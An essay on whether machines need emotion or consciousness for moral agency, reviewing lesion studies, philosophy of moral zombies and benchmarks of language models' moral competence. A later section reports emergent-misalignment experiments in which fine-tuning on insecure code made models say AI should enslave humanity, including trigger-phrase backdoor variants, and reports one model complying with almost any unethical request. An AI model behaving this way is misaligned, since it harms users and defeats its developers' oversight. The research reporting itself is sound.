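Michael Koenigs and his colleagues published the best-known study in 2007. They gave 50 short scenarios to six patients with damage to this area on both sides of the brain, 12 people with brain damage elsewhere and 12 people with none. The groups gave similar answers to most scenarios, but the six patients were more likely to approve of directly harming one person when that was the only way to save several, for example by smothering a crying baby so that enemy soldiers don't find a group of hiding villagers.

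Psychologists call this a utilitarian answer, because it favours the greatest total benefit, and they call a refusal to harm even one person deontological. The patients' answers suggest that an emotional aversion to harming people normally affects moral judgement. They don't show that the patients are bad at moral judgement, since some careful philosophers would also give the utilitarian answer. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people whose skin shows a stronger stress response to such dilemmas are less likely to endorse the harm, and patients with this damage don't show the response before endorsing it. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* reports that people with frontal head injuries, and those with a form of dementia that blunts social emotions, also tend to give utilitarian answers.

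*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region best known for its role in memory. These patients approved of the utilitarian option less often than healthy people, and their skin responses showed more emotional arousal.

The way patients with ventromedial damage treat intentions is better evidence of a problem with competence. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that they judge most moral questions normally but tend to go by the outcome of an act and ignore what the person meant to do. Suppose a clerk deliberately changes a digit in the claimant's file to stop her payments, but the computer rejects the change. Someone who judges only by outcomes would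 see little wrong with this. That is a fairly serious mistake, but it may come from trouble imagining things that aren't in front of the patient rather than from a lack of feeling.

The idea that these patients simply feel less also doesn't explain how they play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If they reject it, neither gets anything. As *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out, patients with this damage reject unfair offers more often than other people, apparently because they react to unfairness more strongly. The same damage may blunt some emotions and make others harder to control. The studies also differ in that people playing the game win or lose real money, while the moral dilemmas, such as whether to smother a baby, are hypothetical.

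Damage in early life has much worse effects than damage in adulthood, which leaves most moral judgement intact. The patients mentioned earlier, who had injuries to this region in infancy, never learned moral rules, and *The neurobiology of moral sense* also reports that early damage can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. A plausible explanation is that people need emotion to *acquire* moral competence in childhood but can later use much of what they learned without it. If so, we can learn little from the human evidence about whether a machine needs emotion, because a machine doesn't have to learn morality as a child does.

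### Autism and two kinds of empathy

Kennett (2002), in *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*, uses autism to test whether psychopaths are amoral because they lack empathy. Psychologists have often said that autistic people lack empathy too, yet many autistic people care about doing what is right. Kennett concluded that the moral thinking of autistic people without an intellectual disability supports a Kantian account of moral agency over a Humean one. On her view, a person can be moral by taking reasons and duties seriously, even if they don't readily share other people's feelings.

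This is a philosophical interpretation of existing descriptions, not an experiment. Others have drawn a much harsher conclusion from the same premise. *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020), a post on the blog Critical Neurodiversity, criticises philosophers for treating autistic people as deficient moral agents. Deborah Barnbaum takes the extreme position that they fall outside the moral community, while Nathan Stout claims only that they struggle with the finer details of moral judgement.

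Both arguments may rest on confusing two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what someone else is thinking or feeling, and affective empathy is sharing the feeling. Semler describes research suggesting that psychopaths are good at cognitive empathy but poor at affective empathy, while autistic people show the opposite pattern. On this evidence, many autistic people have the kind of empathy that sentimentalists consider important, so their moral concern doesn't count against Hume's view. The philosopher Elisa Aaltola uses the contrast to argue that moral agency requires affective empathy.

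Semler replies that psychopaths' behavior could have another explanation. They may be moral agents who understand morality and choose to ignore it, or they may have trouble controlling their own conduct. Nobody has found a person who reasons well about other people's feelings, has normal self-control and completely lacks affective empathy. Studies of people therefore can't show whether an agent with all three traits could have a moral sense, but a machine might be such an agent.

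### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves in exactly the same way but has no experiences. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, applies the idea to ethics. A moral zombie would give to charity, defend the vulnerable and apologise for its mistakes, but it would feel no empathy, guilt or pain. Véliz thinks that algorithms resemble moral zombies in a limited way, since they make decisions that matter to people and feel nothing. She argues that neither can be a moral agent:

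1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and is accountable to others for what it does.
2. To act for moral reasons, an agent has to understand why harming or helping someone matters, and care about it.
3. Only a sentient being, one that can feel pleasure and pain, can understand and care in this way.
4. Moral zombies and algorithms are not sentient.
5. Therefore, they are not moral agents.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. In Véliz's example, a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, because it has no idea what hurting is. A robot might likewise offer to carry someone's heavy shopping only because it has been instructed to. Véliz thinks a man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what it is like to be in pain and can imagine something worse, so she doesn't think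 we need to have had every kind of pain. But an agent that has never felt pleasure or pain has nothing to start from, and she writes that its "values" would only be "items on a list".

Véliz argues that greater intelligence alone wouldn't make machines moral agents. She cites the orthogonality thesis and psychopaths, who can be very intelligent without appreciating moral reasons. Psychopaths show that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency, but because they are sentient, they don't show that sentience is the missing ingredient. Véliz accepts that sentience isn't sufficient either, and suggests that moral emotions may also be necessary. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who can tolerate more pain tend to be more callous. This fits her view, but a correlation in people is weak evidence about a being that feels no pain at all.

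A functionalist, who thinks a mental state is whatever does a certain job in a system, would say that anything that always acts like a moral agent is one. Véliz has two replies. First, she doubts that a machine could ever match us, because its rules would be only rough substitutes for morality. For example, a robot with a rule against making people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. Programmers could add an exception, but there would always be another case they hadn't foreseen. This is a good objection to agent C, but it doesn't affect the moral zombie, which by definition acts as well as a person in every case. It is also weaker against systems that learn from examples instead of following a list of rules.

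She also replies that treating algorithms as moral agents will let the people who build and use them escape blame. When the benefits office wrongly stops someone's payments, its managers would probably like to blame the software. That is a good reason to be careful about calling a machine a moral agent, whether or not it is one. We could also hold the managers responsible without denying that the machine has a moral sense, just as we can blame a manager for ordering a clerk to do something wrong without denying that the clerk has one.

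### Accountability and living bodies

Kenneth Himma argues that moral agents must be conscious, based on what we mean by holding someone accountable. He thinks a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong involves understanding moral concepts, grasping basic principles, noticing the facts that make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly to clear cases. In his view, all these capacities require consciousness. He adds that praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can have feelings such as pride and shame.

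The last point is the most persuasive. Locking up a machine that doesn't mind it would not punish the machine. But the point is about responsibility, and the abilities Himma lists under knowledge of right and wrong resemble the skills Kilov and colleagues use to define moral competence. Someone may not need to be able to feel shame to notice that a clerk has mistyped a number and that the claimant will suffer for it. Himma could be right about blame, and B, or even an unconscious D, could still make excellent moral judgements.

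Torrance's *Ethics and consciousness in artificial agents* describes a more demanding position, the "Organic view". According to this view, sentience depends on how living things organise and maintain themselves, so computers are unlikely to have it however much information they can process. Without sentience, they can't exercise the "empathic rationality" that moral agency requires. If the Organic view is correct, improving an ordinary computer's software can't give it a full moral sense. Torrance doesn't claim to have proved the view, but says that people who want to build ethical machines should take it seriously.

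### Moor's grades

James Moor seems at first to agree that consciousness is necessary. The lower two of his four types of ethical agent, discussed earlier, are impact agents, which only have ethical effects, and implicit agents, which only have built-in safeguards. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, he describes an explicit ethical agent as one that acts *from* ethics, not just in line with it, and can resolve conflicts between principles. A full ethical agent can do all this and also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will.

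Moor includes consciousness in the full grade because he models that grade on normal adult humans, who are conscious. He doubts that ethical judgement requires it. A chess computer isn't conscious but plays well because it gets the right information and processes it properly, and Moor asks why ethics should be different. By his definition, an unconscious D would be an explicit agent but not a full one.

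The claimant's suffering is a large part of what makes it wrong to stop her payments, whereas a chess move is good or bad regardless of anyone's feelings. A machine without feelings might therefore miss what matters. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the same account, Moor (2007) suggests giving the machine a theory of human needs and of the behaviour that reveals them. It could then infer what people feel, much as a doctor can recognise a migraine without having had one. This could give it the information needed for many moral judgements, but not a motive to act on them.

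Véliz thinks that the explicit and full grades are the same, because no agent could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without being sentient. If "adequately" means "with the right result", an unfeeling machine could be a counterexample, but if it means "with real understanding", no test of the machine's decisions alone could refute her claim. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, objects to the scale on different grounds, arguing that Moor's weaker ethical agents aren't agents at all.

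### Mind-less morality

Floridi and Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), avoid the question of understanding by proposing a "mind-less morality", in which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. To qualify, it must respond to its surroundings, change its own state without an outside stimulus, and change the rules by which it operates. Whether it meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which features an observer chooses to consider. The observer also sets a moral threshold for those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any violates it.

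Suppose an auditor of the benefits office looks only at wrongful suspensions and sets the threshold at zero. If A and B can learn, both are moral agents, and both become evil on the Friday the claimant's payments stop. A's failure to notice the mistake makes no difference. C's rule never changes, so an auditor who can see the rule would not count C as an agent.

Véliz explains that Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable if it is the source of a good or evil action, and responsible only if it also has the right intentions. She replies that anyone who can identify a moral agent must also be able to evaluate it as responsible. The disagreement is partly about terminology. An auditor may well want to call a system's conduct harmful without speculating about its mind. But an agent can meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions without being able to recognise wrongdoing, so their theory doesn't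 show that an unconscious machine could have a moral sense.

### Could D be unconscious?

Semler accepts the usual, stricter idea of a moral agent as something that can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility, but thinks such an agent could lack consciousness. Semler argues for this by examining the abilities that seem most likely to require experience.

A moral agent has to be able to act intentionally, which usually means having beliefs, desires and intentions. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything. Someone can also want a marker pen to write on a whiteboard without any feeling of longing, though desires seem more closely tied to feeling than beliefs do. On a popular theory, a desire is just a state that combines with beliefs to produce action.

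The agent also needs moral concepts, and the concept of pain is the hardest case. We each know pain from the inside, but we also have a third-person concept of it, which we use to think about other people's pain. An unconscious agent could know that people want pain to stop, that it changes how they behave and that causing it is usually wrong. Semler uses the same idea against Rodogno. A person blind from birth can't make every connection sighted people make between colours and moods, but it would be too strict to say that she has no concept of red.

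Semler describes moral understanding using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation, give one in their own words, draw the right conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling. We also don't seem to reach moral understanding simply by extending our own experience. A person who has felt sad can't assume they know what depression is like, and nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, but we can still understand why it might be wrong to hurt one.

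Véliz would answer that the people in these examples have all felt some pain. Semler admits that this is a difficulty, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and calls the claim partly speculative. The examples show that people can learn a great deal about suffering from descriptions, but not that a being with no experience could understand why suffering matters, rather than just know that people treat it as if it does. Still, it is hard to name a practical moral judgement that such a being would get wrong because of this gap. In the survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner, people grouped morality with abilities such as planning and not with feelings such as pain, so an unfeeling moral agent may not seem absurd to everyone.

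The disagreement about motivation is harder to settle. Véliz quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker, who thinks someone with no emotions would see all options as equal. But the simple planner described earlier had no emotions and still gave its options different values. Véliz could reply that the planner ranks the options without any of them mattering to it. Semler thinks an unconscious agent could desire other people's well-being, and might even be less selfish than we are, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own desires.

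Whether this counts as moral motivation depends on why we want to know. If we want to predict what a powerful machine will do, a stable desire for the claimant's welfare that responds to moral reasons is enough, even if the machine feels nothing. If we want to know whether the machine has a human-like mind, the missing feelings matter, because people's concern for others nearly always involves feeling. An unconscious D could therefore act as reliably as a good official but have a very different mind.

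Responsibility has the closest connection with consciousness. The philosopher P. F. Strawson based it on attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and Semler accepts that people who hold such emotion-centred theories won't be convinced. In 2025, Paul Formosa and two colleagues argued that current AI systems lack real agency and autonomy, but that future ones might achieve a limited form of moral agency without consciousness. They think only conscious beings are owed moral consideration, so such a machine would have duties towards us, but we would have none towards it.

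Developers can therefore put moral competence on a list of abilities without first solving the problem of consciousness, unless Véliz, Himma or Torrance is right about what moral understanding requires. The table shows what each author requires. Kant and Kennett are missing from the last column because they deny that morality depends on sympathy or empathy but don't claim that an unconscious being could be moral. Floridi and Sanders are missing because they don't require moral agents to have competence, motivation or responsibility.

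| | Requires emotion | Requires consciousness | Requires neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | Hume; Rodogno, for the concept of moral wrongness | Véliz; Himma; the Organic view that Torrance describes | Moor, for explicit ethical agents; Semler |
| Moral motivation | Hume; possibly Véliz, who thinks moral emotions may be necessary | Véliz | Semler, if desires need not involve feeling |
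| Responsibility | Strawson and other emotion-centred theorists | Himma; Véliz | Semler |

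## Do moral competence and general capability come apart in current AI systems?

Moral competence and general capability are partly independent in current AI systems. Current language models can describe much of what people consider right and wrong, and more capable models have usually done this better. But how a model behaves depends much more on how its developers train it than on how capable it is, and a little extra training can make it behave badly while leaving most of its abilities intact. Researchers can study this without deciding whether a model is conscious, but they have to decide what counts as evidence of moral competence, and they disagree about that.

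### Three problems for moral tests

In *Nature* in February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors, from Google DeepMind and several universities, described three problems that a good test of moral competence has to overcome. The first, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may reach the right answer by imitating moral reasoning without doing any. Models have also been trained on most published dilemmas and the experts' commentary on them, so a good answer to a familiar case may be memorised.

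One remedy is to use cases that the training data is unlikely to contain. Okdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish news article about the paper, gives the example of a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child, who will genetically be the son's half-sibling. This looks a little like incest, but the moral considerations are different, and a model that treats the two alike is probably reacting to words associated with a taboo. Another remedy is to ask the same question in several ways. The UAB Reporter (2026) quotes the paper on a study in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply.

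The second problem is that many considerations bear on any moral case, and which ones matter depends on the context. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and her co-authors propose testing models on sets of cases that differ in one detail at a time, some relevant and some not. In the benefits office, a tester could change how much money the claimant has left, which should affect the model's judgement, and then the day of the week, which shouldn't.

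The third problem is moral pluralism. Moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life, but companies sell the same model worldwide. May and his co-authors suggest that this may require an international effort to write tests for particular cultures. A model's competence can also vary by language. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a research summary, describes a 2024 study that gave models the Defining Issues Test. GPT-4 scored about as well as graduate students in English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, while two weaker models did no better than chance in Hindi.

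Haas and colleagues recommend both adversarial tests, which try to expose imitation, and confirmatory tests, which look for evidence of competence. May doubts that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. But if there is no adequate test yet, no one has shown that current models lack it either.

### Can models find what matters?

*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral abilities of language models. All but one asked models for a verdict on a case, and 52 compared those verdicts with some standard answer. Fewer than half asked models to justify their verdicts. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, and only one gave a model a raw stream of events in which it had to find the moral issue. Agent A could therefore do well on nearly all these tests.

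In 2025, Kilov and colleagues tried to measure how much models benefit when someone else has already identified the moral issue. They gave six models twelve moral cases from published datasets and tested the five skills in their definition of moral competence. They also collected answers from members of the public and kept the best one for each case. Then 590 people compared pairs of answers without having to say which verdict was right.

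The analysis gives each system a skill score β. The chance that a judge prefers system *i* to system *j* is σ(β<sub>i</sub> − β<sub>j</sub>), where σ is the logistic curve and the public's score is zero. On identifying relevant features, GPT-4o scored 0.33, so judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.14, which corresponds to about 53%. None of the six models did significantly worse than the public on any of the five skills.

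For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote twelve new cases without morally loaded language and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. They also recruited professional philosophers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for identifying relevant features fell to −0.35, which means judges would prefer its answer only about 41% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek Chat also did significantly worse than the public, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well. Once the models had listed some features, they could usually give reasons and reach a conclusion as well as people.

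The drop is real but fairly modest, and its cause is unclear because the new cases were both unfamiliar and noisy. The philosophers did no better than the public, which could mean that moral training adds little here or that ordinary judges can't recognise expert work. Style may also have affected the results. In *A moral Turing test*, a set of experiments published by Google DeepMind, participants agreed less with a moral justification when they believed an AI had written it, whoever the real author was.

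Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, reached a more optimistic conclusion with newer models and a method that needs no judges. They generated 1,000 cases covering five kinds of moral concern, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, in four settings from personal relationships to the treatment of outsiders. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case, then repeated the task after the researchers added an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an earlier chat about something else. A morally sensitive model should give much the same list both times. The researchers compared the meaning of the lists by converting the text into numbers. The lists often changed in length, but for all eight models their similarity in meaning stayed above the threshold the researchers had set.

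This result has two weaknesses. First, A would pass even if it overlooked the same wrong every time, because the test measures whether answers are stable, and the researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the clean cases. Second, the researchers favored cases whose wording scored highest for moral content, whereas the 2025 experiment removed such wording. Models may be good at ignoring distractions when a case is full of words like "betrayed" but worse when a dry file contains a mistyped digit. If so, both studies could be right. The benefits office's cases are more like those in the 2025 experiment.

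The distracting stories came from an earlier experiment. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports that in that experiment such stories could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. In the new study, models listed features rather than giving verdicts. A model could list the same features after reading a sad story but weigh them differently, so stable lists don't rule out unstable judgement.

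### Can they reason about it?

*MOREBENCH* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 dilemmas by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, tests reasoning more directly. In some dilemmas, a person wants advice, for instance on whether to eat an unappetising meal a friend has cooked. In others, an AI has to act by itself. For example, a research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules. Fifty-three specialists, most with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about these cases. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). Another AI model checks which criteria a response meets.

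Chiu and colleagues mainly scored the "thinking traces" that reasoning models produce before they answer. The fourteen models they tested met 81.1% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those for logically weighing considerations against each other. (These averages come from the scores the paper lists for individual models. Its text gives lower ones, 77.5% and 41.5%.) In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not identify the risk that chess students who relied on an AI tutor might play worse in their next tournament. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes planned to give a "balanced analysis" without working out what anyone should do. The higher score is less impressive than the lower one because a model can often satisfy a criterion against harmful advice by leaving something out.

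Zhu and Lazar think the benchmark underestimates the models. The specialists had to list everything a good analysis should consider, while the models only had to discuss the case. A sensible discussion may leave out considerations that its author knows about. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave models the specialists' task on 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the human list each model's list covered.

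| Model | Share of the human list covered by the model's list (%) | Score for the model's ordinary analysis (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

They also found that 44% of the human criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should be general enough to apply to different good answers. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. On a set of 100 cases that favoured the specialists, more than twice as many considerations appeared only in a model's list as appeared only in the human list.

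These are good reasons to question the original scores. But the small models' results are suspicious, because Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, covered more of the specialists' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Moral considerations may be so common in human writing that even small models learn them, or a list of generic points, such as "consider everyone affected", may match the human criteria too easily. In either case, listing considerations is only part of moral competence, and the models differ much more in their ordinary analyses, where they have to select and combine considerations.

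Seth Lazar co-authored the pessimistic experiments of 2025 and both optimistic papers of 2026, so the disagreement is mostly one group of researchers revising its view as methods and models change, rather than a dispute between opposing groups.

### Does moral competence rise with capability?

To test whether moral competence rises with general capability, researchers need a single measure of capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues built one from many models' scores on standard tests of abilities such as knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that best captures the differences between models. That combination accounted for most of the differences, much like Spearman's *g* in people.

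Ren and colleagues then compared each model's rank on this capability score with its rank on various safety tests. With *n* models and a difference *d* between each model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank first to fifth in capability, and they rank in the same order on a moral test except that the top two swap places. The squared rank differences then sum to 2, and Spearman's ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. If their moral ranks are instead third, fifth, first, fourth and second, the squared differences sum to 26 and ρ is −0.3.

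Scores on ETHICS, the dataset that supplies the small moral test in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, correlated strongly with general capability, at around 0.8. Scores on MACHIAVELLI, which records how often an AI deceives or harms others while playing text-based games, followed capability much less closely. This difference makes sense because ETHICS mostly tests whether a model knows what people would call wrong, which it can learn from the same text it learns history from, while in MACHIAVELLI a model has to choose what to do when harming someone may help it win.

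Later evidence on moral competence is more mixed. MINT Lab reports that Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) gave 52 models dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another. Larger models' choices were closer to people's, with a correlation of −0.54 between model size and distance from human preferences. But agreement with people is a poor measure of whether a moral judgment is sound, and the models also exaggerated human preferences. On a scale of how strongly a factor affects the choice, GPT-4 often scored above 0.9 where people scored about 0.6. Newer versions of a model did not reliably agree with people more than older ones.

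*MOREBENCH* compared moral reasoning with four other measures, covering mathematics, coding, general expert knowledge and users' preferences, and found correlations between −0.245 and 0.216. Chiu and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks can't predict moral reasoning. That is probably too strong, because with fourteen models, an observed correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The comparison between models is also uneven, because companies often publish only summaries of their models' thinking traces. In addition, small models tend to write longer traces and so meet more criteria. After Chiu and colleagues corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five model families.

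The models were also all fairly capable, so the comparison could miss an effect of capability that would appear across a wider range. Zhu and Lazar's table covers such a range, and its three large models score between 68% and 72% for their ordinary analyses, compared with 53% to 58% for the small ones. Capability therefore seems to help with moral reasoning, though it may not explain much of the difference between leading models.

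Conduct differs between leading models too. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* reports on Philosophy Bench, a test by Benedict Brady that gives models 100 ethically difficult requests. In one, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 went along with 24% of requests that would break a moral duty, while xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out almost anything users asked for. The test doesn't show that Claude is right to refuse so often. Also, the answers were scored by three AI models, including Opus 4.7. But both companies were selling these as leading systems, so the gap probably reflects training decisions more than ability.

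### Training a model to misbehave

Comparisons between different models can't show what would happen if someone changed one model's conduct and nothing else about it. Experiments on emergent misalignment come closer. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported this effect in 2025, and *Nature* published a version of their paper in 2026. They took models already trained to be helpful and harmless, including GPT-4o, and fine-tuned them (trained them a little further) on about 6,000 new examples. In each example, a user asks for help with some code, and the assistant provides code with a security flaw that it doesn't mention.

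The researchers then asked the models about other subjects. The fine-tuned GPT-4o sometimes wrote that AI should enslave humanity, praised dictators or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a short list of questions chosen to bring out the effect, while the original model almost never did. The rate reached about half in some later models.

The flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same code had almost no effect on the model's answers to unrelated questions. In another variant, the assistant wrote flawed code only if the request contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model behaved badly on unrelated questions only when they included that phrase.

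These models kept most of their abilities, including writing code and holding a conversation. The researchers counted a bad answer only if it was coherent. Smaller models were damaged more and often produced nonsense. However, when Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on bad medical advice and similar material, nearly all the answers were coherent, and up to about 40% were misaligned.

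The trigger experiment shows the difference between ability and conduct especially clearly, since the model is the same with and without the phrase. The models also seem to have kept at least some of their moral competence, because a model can't react differently to the security class without some way of distinguishing an assistant that betrays its user from one that helps a teacher. In related work, Betley and others found that a model trained to write insecure code would describe its own code as insecure. Such a model looks more like B, which recognises the wrong and does it anyway, than like A.

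### Separate from ability, or all of a piece?

One natural conclusion is that a model's morality is separable from its abilities, as the orthogonality thesis suggests. Training can also improve conduct. MINT Lab describes a 2021 experiment in which Hendrycks and others used a language model's knowledge of everyday morality to guide agents playing text adventures. The agents behaved immorally 39% less often and did just as well at the games.

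The experiments also support a different idea, that a model's values form a single trait. If its values were like the simple planner's table, with a separate entry for each outcome, training it to write bad code would change how it writes code but not what it says about dictators. Instead, the bad behaviour spread well beyond code. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found a possible reason. Inside an affected model, they identified a pattern of activity associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening this pattern made the model behave worse, and weakening it made the model behave better. The model may have learned to play a villain, which would explain why it behaved badly in other areas too. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to undo most of the harm.

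The two ideas are compatible, because the first is about how values relate to ability and the second is about how values relate to one another. If a model's values are unified, that matters to developers, because a small lapse or correction in training could have wide effects. But it wouldn't show that a capable model has to be good, since bad values can be as unified as good ones.

The experiments are weaker evidence about how a model *acquires* its abilities. Betley and colleagues started with models that had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including moral writing, and had been trained to behave well. Fine-tuning such a model is therefore more like injuring an adult's brain than an infant's. The results show that a model can keep most of its abilities after its conduct changes, which counts against the idea that moral responsiveness would be hard to remove without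 damaging other abilities. Railton's suggestion that moral responsiveness and general ability develop together could still be right. Testing it would require training a model from scratch on text with the moral content removed and seeing what else it failed to learn. That would be difficult, because so much of history, law, fiction and ordinary conversation is about how people treat one another.

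### From conduct to motivation

B would do well on almost every test of competence described here. Snoswell and colleagues believe today's models are a little like B, because their moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. They see this gap as an opportunity, since a model that can recognise good conduct can help train itself or another model to behave better.

Tests of conduct come closer to measuring motivation, but they don't measure it directly. When Claude refuses to hand over customer data, it may be responding to the customers' interests, following a pattern that its developers rewarded, or both. Like agent C's rule, the refusal shows a propensity, so it is only weak evidence of caring.

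Emergent misalignment is one piece of evidence for the facsimile problem, which Libert and colleagues describe as imitating the form of moral reasoning without stable underlying commitments. The original GPT-4o appeared to have such commitments, since it almost never praised dictators or gave dangerous advice in researchers' tests. If training on a few thousand examples of bad code could change that, its good conduct was not very stable. Something like concern may still have been behind the conduct, since indoctrination and brain injury can also change what a person cares about. But people who use a model usually can't see what training it has had, so they would be unwise to assume from its good answers to moral questions that it will keep acting on those answers after further training.

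## What follows from leaving ethical intelligence off the list, or adding it?

People who can't see how a model was trained may trust it because its developer calls it "AGI". The list of abilities behind that label can influence how people think about intelligence, including their own, and can determine when a contract ends or a rule takes effect. Critics of leaving morality off the list mostly worry about how people will see themselves, while the best arguments for leaving it off are about rules and contracts.

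### Paid work and human intelligence

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor describes a 2023 exchange with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who had warned about "superhuman" AI. She asked how a system without empathy, conscious self-reflection or "moral intelligence" could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. Bengio asked back whether she thought her brain wasn't a machine, and why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations.

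Bengio seems to have been discussing what machines could do in principle, while Vallor was asking what we should call the machines we have. Even if a computer could one day have moral intelligence, calling it superhuman before then would be odd. Vallor points out that nobody calls cheetahs superhuman, although they outrun us. Superman counts as superhuman because he also loves, grieves and doubts more intensely than other people.

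Vallor makes a similar complaint about AGI. For decades, she writes, researchers wanted to build a machine equal to the human mind, and IBM still describes the goal as a machine with self-aware consciousness. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI by economically valuable work. Vallor calls this a "bait-and-switch" because it removes everything without a market price from the definition of intelligence. She thinks people who accept the definition will stop seeing compassion or justice as part of intelligence, and will judge themselves and others by how much they produce.

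The criticism of the definition is fair. Someone who looks after a sick parent unpaid uses much the same judgement as a paid nurse, but only the nurse's work counts under the definition. The claim about damage is harder to assess. Vallor's main evidence is that when a speaker points out that ChatGPT only generates expected language, someone in the audience is likely to answer that people do the same. That answer may owe more to computational theories of the mind, which are decades older than OpenAI's charter. Vallor also thinks the effect could go the other way. She hopes that AI's moral deficiencies will remind people of what they value in human intelligence, much as the philosopher Albert Borgmann believed the microwave oven had revived interest in cooking as an art.

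Adding moral sense to the list would not satisfy her. In the abstract of a 2026 talk at the Santa Fe Institute, she urges scientists to abandon the concept of general intelligence altogether, as they abandoned phlogiston (a substance chemists once believed burning things released). Instead of asking when AGI will arrive, she would ask which intelligent capabilities people and the planet need to flourish and don't already have. Moral competence might be a good answer, but it would be something to build or cultivate, and nobody would need to decide whether it belongs to general intelligence.

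### Every list contains values

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that intelligence is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. When we call someone intelligent, we describe what they can do and also approve of it. Anyone who writes an intelligence test therefore has to decide which abilities deserve approval, and they can't settle that with statistics. Even if intelligence is what the tests test, as the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in 1923, psychologists only test what they think is worth testing.

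Definitions of AGI involve many such decisions about what to include. *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks without explaining why. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine could walk into an ordinary American home and make coffee, which seems no harder to check than many mental tasks. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, which would measure commercial skill but not most other things people do well.

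For moral sense, the most important choice in defining intelligence is whether to accept what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the instrumentality thesis, the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. Legg and Hutter's formula depends on this thesis. A definition could instead count the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence. Researchers who accept the thesis are more likely to build machines that pursue their designers' goals but can't question them. Whether we want such machines is a moral and political question, so a definition that encourages them is not neutral.

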